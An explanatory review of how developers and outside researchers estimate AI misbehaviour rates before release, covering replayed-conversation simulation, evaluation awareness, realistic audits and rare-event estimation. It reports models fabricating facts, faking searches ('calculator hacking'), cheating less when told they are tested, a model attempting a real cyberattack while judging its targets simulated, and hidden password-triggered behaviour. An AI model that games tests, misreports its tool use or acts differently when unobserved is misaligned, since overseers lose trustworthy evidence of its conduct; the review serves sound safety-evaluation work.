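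The main difficulty with reusing driving logs is that they cannot show what happens after a new version acts differently. This method avoids that difficulty because the new model writes its own response and the test ends before anyone has to react to it. The method therefore misses harm that develops over several exchanges with the new model, but in early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

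The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour were disallowed content, such as help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a search.

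The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They then improved their method and registered new forecasts after the release, on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

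| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something.

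The method was good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5 times from one release to the next, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses involved extremist content, which no model had produced on that test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes. For the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

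A harder test compared the forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average (p = 0.66). They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But this grouping favours the forecasts in the first group, where the no-change assumption is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and favours the assumption in the second. Nobody knows before release which group a kind of misbehaviour will fall into.

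How the simulation compares overall with the assumption of no change depends mostly on three kinds of misbehavior. Under the paper's scoring rule, the simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. Calculator hacking accounts for most of its remaining deficit, and without that miss the simulation would have roughly tied with the assumption of no change.

The simulation also gave better rate estimates than Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

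These comparisons show only how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts. The grader's false positives raise both the forecast and the "actual" rate, so the two can match even when both are wrong.

### Separating the sources of error

Calculator hacking was about 21 times as common as forecast, at 35.2 per 100,000 responses instead of 1.7. Sampling error cannot explain the difference. A rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three cases in 200,000 replayed conversations. That count gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the upper end is an eighth of the real rate.

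To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment, apart from chance. They then compared this replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. Here the model and the environment were the same, so the difference came from the requests. As ratios,

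actual / forecast = (actual / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / replay of GPT-5.2's conversations).

The first factor is the simulator error and the second is the distribution error. The two errors partly cancelled out for some kinds of misbehaviour. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 for calculator hacking.

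The comparison shows that the environment was at fault, but not which part of it. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the replayed responses, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since corrected this difference. Tools are another likely cause, because a web search replayed weeks later may return different results.

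The distribution error may not stay small. The four models were closely related, and the researchers warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new model could book flights, for example, its users would send requests that appear nowhere in the old conversations. Even during a single model's deployment, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. That suggests replaying the most recent conversations, although some of the variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during these periods.

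A developer can measure part of the environment error before release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. For GPT-5.2, this gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 56.0/37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But across the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this correction reduces the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, because it makes some forecasts worse. The correction assumes that the replay environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, which may be wrong if the new model uses its tools differently.

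### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

The replayed conversations can also reveal problems nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The reported bound, with 95% confidence, is that no new kind was more common than about 1 in 35,000 responses. This assumes that any kind occurring at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations would be detected, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. The rule of three would give a bound about seven times lower, but only if a single case were enough to identify a new kind. Failures too rare to appear in the sample need other methods.

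### Simulating the tools

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder to replay than a chat. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

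To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending in only 11.6% of cases. The share rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A share of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two endings apart.

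A result this close to 50% doesn't rule out flaws that matter for rare failures. If the judge recognised 1 simulated session in 100 and guessed in the rest, the result would be 49.5%. As with glitches in a driving simulator, flaws in 1% of sessions could cause apparent failures that far outnumber the real ones.

OpenAI checked the method more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's Codex sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The replayed rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the error bars. The company has since applied the method to newer models, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating internal Codex traffic.

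### When the model recognises the test

A language model, unlike a crash-test dummy, might behave differently because it is in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. This is in effect a simulator failure, since something in the artificial surroundings changes how the model behaves.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

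Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 conversations that it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of traditional test runs, its failure rate in testing is 1 in 100,000. If it also misclassifies 5.4% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate in use is about 95 times higher. With replayed conversations, the two rates would differ by less than 1%. This is an extreme case. GPT-5.2 could classify the runs when asked, but a model doing a task may not classify them unprompted, or its behaviour may not depend on the classification.

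Models' written comments about being tested are an unreliable guide to whether they recognise a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy institute, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions.

There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour, but the direction of the change varies. In a blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice describes these results, which came from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

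Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six of their models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was not. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

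A tester therefore cannot correct the results just by knowing how often a model suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal states and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. According to the post, the report gives little indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

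A model can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to its evaluation. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says it believes nothing is real.

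### The SayDo robot tasks

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested how six models respond to hidden hazards when they control a robot. In each of eleven laboratory and household tasks, following an innocent instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. For example, an operator asks the robot to finish making a buffer solution, but the two bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. Each task came in six versions, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

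The models acted unsafely in 14% of the chat episodes and 47% of the episodes with a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% in chat to 80% with the arm, while the three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase. Chat was therefore a reasonable substitute for robot control for only some of the models.

Alt also used a classifier to look for signs in the models' reasoning that they suspected a test. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected one and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused this difference, simulated tests would make the model look safer than it would be in use.

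However, these figures combine all six versions of the tasks. DeepSeek suspected a test in about half of its chat episodes, where it almost never acted unsafely. When it controlled the robot through text, it suspected a test in only 9% of episodes and acted unsafely in 48%. Even if suspicion had no effect within any version, this mix would produce unsafe rates of about 28% with suspicion and 37% without it, a gap roughly two-thirds as large as the one observed.

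Alt cautions that suspicion does not appear to affect outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the correct answer might be to refuse, but then decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and mixed the chemicals. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reaches its decision.

### Making tests more realistic

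*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) describes attempts to make artificial tests harder to recognise. They build on Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario, plays the users and tools, and tries to draw out misbehaviour from another. In the first method, the auditing model drafts several versions of each message. A copy of the model under test points out what looks artificial, and the audit continues with the version it judges most realistic.

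They then showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose ordinary audits in 10% of comparisons and refined ones in 26%. The share rose from 14% to 23% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5. Even with the refined audits, all four models chose the real conversation in about three-quarters of comparisons or more.

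Their second method runs the tested model inside real agent software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools match those in actual use. In coding tasks, this method raised GPT-5.5's figure from 0.1% to 3%, and both methods together raised it to 9%. When the researchers used audits to recreate real coding sessions, the best single method still won fewer than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

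Models also behaved differently in more realistic audits. GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps in the original audits, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, but rarely did so in the realistic ones, so contrived scenarios may have caused some of its apparent misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work, which the original audits had missed. Ahlqvist and colleagues also describe a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero.

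Refining every message to make it more realistic takes roughly as much computing as lengthening each audit from 30 turns to 235, and longer audits found more worrying behaviour. The refined audits also tended to drift from the behaviour they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. Even a perfectly realistic audit would not let us estimate the probability of failure, because nobody knows how often its invented scenario occurs in real use.

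### What outsiders can estimate

Independent researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with older versions of ChatGPT. Users agreed to share these chats in return for free access in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

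*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So if the WildChat forecast is 20 per 100,000, the real rate is probably between 2 and 220 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the old chats at about the real rate, although the chats long predate the model.

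Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either, which makes some kinds of deception harder to detect. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a guess as a fact, because the final response may give no sign that the model was unsure.

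WildChat is much less useful for agents. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

Researchers can also use the same chats to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned response. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods produced almost the same ranking. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI grader might favour OpenAI's models, although a second OpenAI grader gave nearly the same order. They also suggest that both methods may mostly be measuring common faults, such as invented facts, so a high rank may be weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

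With 100,000 public chats and no access to private data, an outsider can estimate the rates of ordinary chat failures to within about an order of magnitude and roughly compare models. If a kind of misbehaviour never appears, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on its rate, but only for requests like those in WildChat. The outsider can't tell how well that bound applies to current users unless the developer publishes at least some real rates for comparison.

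## How can language-model failures too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10 million. A developer who replays a million conversations before release has only about a 10% chance of seeing such a failure. If none appears, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which is 30 times the true rate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure in one message out of 10 million would happen about 250 times a day after release.

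Chance enters twice. Users send different requests, and a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same request safely 9,999 times and dangerously once. Write r(x) for the chance that the model's response to request x is a failure. Then

p = the average of r(x) over requests x drawn from P0.

### Low-probability estimation

Wu and Hilton (2024) posed a problem they call low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output meets an exact test, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling.

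Wu and Hilton studied this in a setting simple enough to check estimates against the true probabilities. Their language models had one, two or four layers, which is tiny by modern standards, and always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so r(x) was either 0 or 1. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 independently drawn tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. A "failure" meant that the model chose one particular token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model runs.

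Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. One measures how much each possible token at each position raises the target token's score on average, then makes the helpful tokens more frequent. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss inputs that work only in combination, such as those with two identical tokens at the end. The other method walks from input to input by replacing one token at a time. It samples from

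g(x) proportional to p0(x) × e^(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the model's score for the target token, and a smaller T concentrates the walk on high-scoring inputs. The usual weights then correct for the oversampling.

Unlike both methods above, activation extrapolation can give a nonzero estimate without finding an input that fails. It uses activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Wu and Hilton recorded the last activations for 65,000 random inputs and split each set into two parts: its component in one direction that leads towards the target token, and everything else. They treated the two parts as independent and paired every first part with every second part, which gave 4.3 billion artificial sets. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. At best, when both parts contribute equally to the failure, estimating a probability of 1 in 100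 million takes about 10,000 inputs instead of 100 million.

The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the paper's squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 13 | 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's shortfall | 11 | 12 |
| Activation extrapolation by recombining parts | 7 | 9 |
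| Importance sampling, position by position | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling by random walk | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk overtook the simpler version in the larger model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The internal signal can also be a poor guide. For hexadecimal strings in the four-layer model, the position-by-position method was typically off by a factor of 13, compared with 16 for the single guess. Activation extrapolation improved with more runs but stopped improving before it matched importance sampling, because the two parts are not really independent. All these results are somewhat better than a tester could expect, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, which a tester would not have.

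They remain interested in activation extrapolation because an output's probability can be easy to work out even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero. But the outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability of any one is about 1 in 2^256.

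No user sends strings of independent tokens. Wu and Hilton suggest that another generative model could supply more realistic inputs. They also discuss a deliberately wide distribution that gives some probability to every input that might arrive, including an attacker's, but this would require estimating extremely small probabilities. If the wide distribution picks each token evenly from 50,000, a particular 20-token request has a probability of about 10^−94. If one in a million real requests is that request, it is 10^88 times as common in real use as under the wide distribution. The estimated failure probability under the wide distribution would have to be below 10^−95 to guarantee that such requests cause fewer than 1 failure in 10 million real requests.

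Harmful behaviour also has no exact test, but Wu and Hilton point out that a grader can supply one. For example, "writes buggy code" can mean that GPT-4, asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "yes". The calculation then estimates how often the grader answers "yes", including false alarms. People can read the flagged examples from importance sampling and discard the false ones, but activation extrapolation produces no examples to read.

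### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure what they call the elicitation probability, r(x), for a few hundred requests and use the highest values to forecast the highest value among many thousands.

Extreme value theory suggests how. First stretch the scale by defining a score y = −ln(−ln r), which rises with r. For a wide class of distributions, the share of requests scoring above y eventually falls exponentially:

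S(y) ≈ e^(−(y−μ)/β).

The riskiest of n requests scores about as high as the level that only 1 in n exceeds. Setting S(y) equal to 1/n gives y = μ + β ln n, and undoing the stretch gives

−ln r_n ≈ e^(−μ) × n^(−β).

So each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln r_n by the same factor. Suppose r is 10^−6 for the top 1 in 100 requests and 10^−4 for the top 1 in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, r will be 10^−2.67 for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the top 1 in 100,000. If the tester had measured 10^−5 instead of 10^−4 for the top 1 in 1,000, the forecast for the top 1 in 100,000 would be about 50 times lower. Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest scores, so we should expect errors of this kind.

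The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. It used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 47 on average, compared with about 235 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. When the method used 1,000 requests, the factor fell to about 22. Its forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve.

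In these tests, r was the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate exactly. A model could give the same information in other words, so r underestimates the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but many of the highest probabilities were already large, which leaves less room for error. A grader would detect more kinds of harmful answer than a keyword search, but if its false alarms outnumbered the real failures, the fitted line would mostly reflect the grader's mistakes.

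The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the measured ones, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Suppose 1 in 10,000 real requests is of a new kind, to which the model responds dangerously a tenth of the time. These requests alone would produce 1 failure per 100,000 requests. Even if the new kind had already existed at that rate when the measurements were made, a sample of 1,000 requests would have had only about a 10% chance of including one. Replayed conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, are more realistic than machine-written requests, but they also predate the new model.

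### Making each request cheaper to measure

If r(x) is 1 in 10,000, measuring it to within 10% by repeated sampling takes about a million responses to a single request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number with importance sampling. They make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its activations, sample responses from this unsafe version, and reweight them to match the original model's output distribution.

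Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also estimated how often harmful answers occur by importance sampling, drawing responses from an unsafe version of the model and weighting them to correct for the difference between the two models. These estimates generally agreed with the counts from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, which 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check. Like any importance sampler, the method can also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely produces.

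Rewording a request can change r greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to get around the safety training. For one request to Phi-4, r rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A tester who has precisely measured r for one wording may therefore know little about how the model responds to other wordings of the same request.

### Weighted Ensemble

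Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and redirect computation among its partial responses as it writes. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, comes from molecular simulation. It starts many equally weighted responses to the same request and pauses them every few tokens. At each pause, it sorts the partial responses into groups and gives every group the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight equally. When the responses are complete, the sum of the failures' weights is the estimated probability of failure.

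For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 partial responses look harmless and 10 look worrying. The method continues 500 copies from each group. Each worrying copy has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 5 of them end in failure, they add 0.0001 to the estimated failure probability. Failures that rare would probably not appear in 1,000 ordinary responses.

The estimate is right on average however the method groups the responses, but it varies more between runs when the groups are poor. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a prompt, and a story counted as a failure if a classifier scored it as toxic. The true probability of failure was about 1.24 × 10^−5, and each run could use 14,336 samples. The table shows how the grouping affected the results.

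| How the method grouped partial stories | Standard deviation of the estimates | Samples crude counting needs, relative to the method |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 × 10^−5 | 0.18 times |
| By toxicity score | 4.8 × 10^−5 | 0.38 times |
| By activations, then by toxicity score | 2.0 × 10^−5 | 2.2 times |

Using the toxicity score alone took more samples than crude counting would have. A story's opening words reveal little about how it will end, but the activations apparently carried some early information. Even the best grouping only halved the number of samples needed, and a single estimate was typically wrong by about 160%. Liu and colleagues report that one version's average came within 1% of the reference value, but this was partly luck, because the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories.

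They also tested the method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The reference rate for a request about illegal goods was 0.25%. The version using activations estimated 0.31%, and the version using only the harm score estimated 0.40%. These failures are too common to show how well the method works for failure rates of 1 in 10 million.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4. When they reused the old samples, the activation-guided versions gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference. Importance sampling modeled on Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Reusing samples can also help after people correct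 a grader's definition, but it cannot make a bad grader reliable.

The method estimates r(x) for one request at a time. If the requests are unrealistic, averaging precise estimates of r(x) still gives the wrong p. The method also works best with access to the model's activations, which outside testers often lack.

### Splitting over activations and prompts

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply adaptive splitting to the models and target tokens that Wu and Hilton used. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from random inputs and draw many artificial sets of activations from it. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. Splitting then proceeds as usual until the target token ranks first, with small changes to the copies that keep them plausible under the fitted distribution.

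This approach doesn't search for a failing input, so it produces fewer estimates of zero than importance sampling. But it estimates the failure probability under the fitted distribution, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. For hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced this mainly to the tail of the fitted distribution, which more sampling would not fix. A new distribution of requests requires a new fit, and a behaviour without an exact test has no ready-made margin for the method to increase.

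Splitting can also be applied to prompts, without access to the model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. They varied the numbers to find prompts that produced longer and longer responses. With 3,700 runs, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort exceeds 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 such prompts. For GPT-5.4, they estimated a rate of 1.3% with 1,900 runs, but they could have measured a rate that high with the same number of runs by sampling prompts at random and counting the long responses.

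The estimates depend heavily on the assumed requests. When Eshra and colleagues changed the surrogate, the estimate for one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%, although the model and the definition of failure were the same. They therefore offer the figures as a way to compare models on common prompts, not as estimates of how often real users will see the failure.

### Grading the estimators

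It is also hard to say which of these estimators is best. The table compares three ways of scoring an estimate when the true probability is 1 in a billion. Lower scores are better. The last column uses the rule Parulekar and Liu propose, at its symmetric setting.

| Estimate | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 × 10^−18 | infinite | 30 |
| Ten times too low | 0.8 × 10^−18 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
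| Ten times too high | 81 × 10^−18 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Under squared error, a method that always estimates zero scores far better than one whose estimates are ten times too high. Squared error also tends to grow with the size of the probability, so the most common targets dominate any average. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. But a single estimate of zero makes this loss infinite, so they needed the adjustment based on known answers.

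Parulekar and Liu's rule, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p^(α−2) × the integral from p to p̂ of (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth, with more weight near zero. The small number ε prevents division by zero, and the factor in front makes a tenfold error produce about the same loss for a common target as for a rare one. The parameter α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. The two penalties are about equal at α = 1.5, and underestimates get the larger penalty at α = 2. With ε = 0, the rule reduces to squared error at α = 0, apart from a scaling factor, and to the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2. For any fixed setting, reporting the true probability gives the lowest loss, so a method can't improve its score by deliberately raising or lowering its estimates.

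The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, adaptive splitting was best in the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with activation extrapolation in the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation extrapolation did better than adaptive splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but should decide on that preference before seeing the results.

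Applying a scoring rule still requires knowing the true probabilities. Even with 4.3 billion runs, a target with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times, so the "true" value has a typical error of 48%. Researchers can therefore test these methods only on failures common enough to count in a very large number of runs, and must partly assume that the methods are accurate on rarer ones.

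### From single tokens to long tasks

Wu and Hilton concede that single-token failures are unrealistic, since a developer worried about a particular token could block it. More important failures, such as an agent quietly sabotaging a project, may take hundreds of steps.

Some of the methods will probably carry over, because the mathematics of importance sampling and splitting applies to any event that a test can detect. Researchers also moved from single tokens in four-layer models to complete answers from models with billions of parameters between 2024 and 2026. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations, which multiplies the weights over all the model's turns and uses a simulated user to write the replies.

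In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply methods from physics that treat a whole text as one path. They cut a story at a random point, let a small model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours unusual texts. They note that a measure needing little computation can steer the search while a more demanding one defines the event. This would suit searches for harmful conduct, where carefully judging every draft would be impractical.

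Long outputs are a serious obstacle, however, because the weights compound as they do with reused driving logs. If steering the model raises the average squared weight by only 1% per token, that average grows 21,000-fold over 1,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues can limit this growth by steering only the opening tokens, which makes sense when the main question is whether the model refuses, but an agent may make its harmful choice much later. Weighted Ensemble avoids these weights, but to copy a half-finished task, the tester must also copy the files, accounts and websites that the agent has changed. The method also needs an early sign of trouble, and even in a short story the toxicity score provided one too late.

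Some harmful behaviour may give no early sign. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password resembles the SHA-256 example, because a search cannot use near misses to get closer to the password. Activation extrapolation might help if ordinary inputs left some trace of the hidden behaviour, but nobody has shown this for a large model. In Wu and Hilton's results, the method's error grew from one-layer to four-layer models, which is a discouraging trend.

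The benefit of adding these methods to a test of real requests depends on how the failures are spread across requests. Suppose again that the overall rate is 1 in 10 million. If 1 request in 10,000 has an r of 1 in 1,000, a million replayed conversations include about 100 such requests. If the model responds once to each, all 100 responses will probably be safe, but importance sampling or Weighted Ensemble could reveal the risk. If the failures instead come from 1 request in 10 million that always produces harm, the replayed conversations have a 90% chance of missing it, in which case measuring r more precisely for the other requests won't help.
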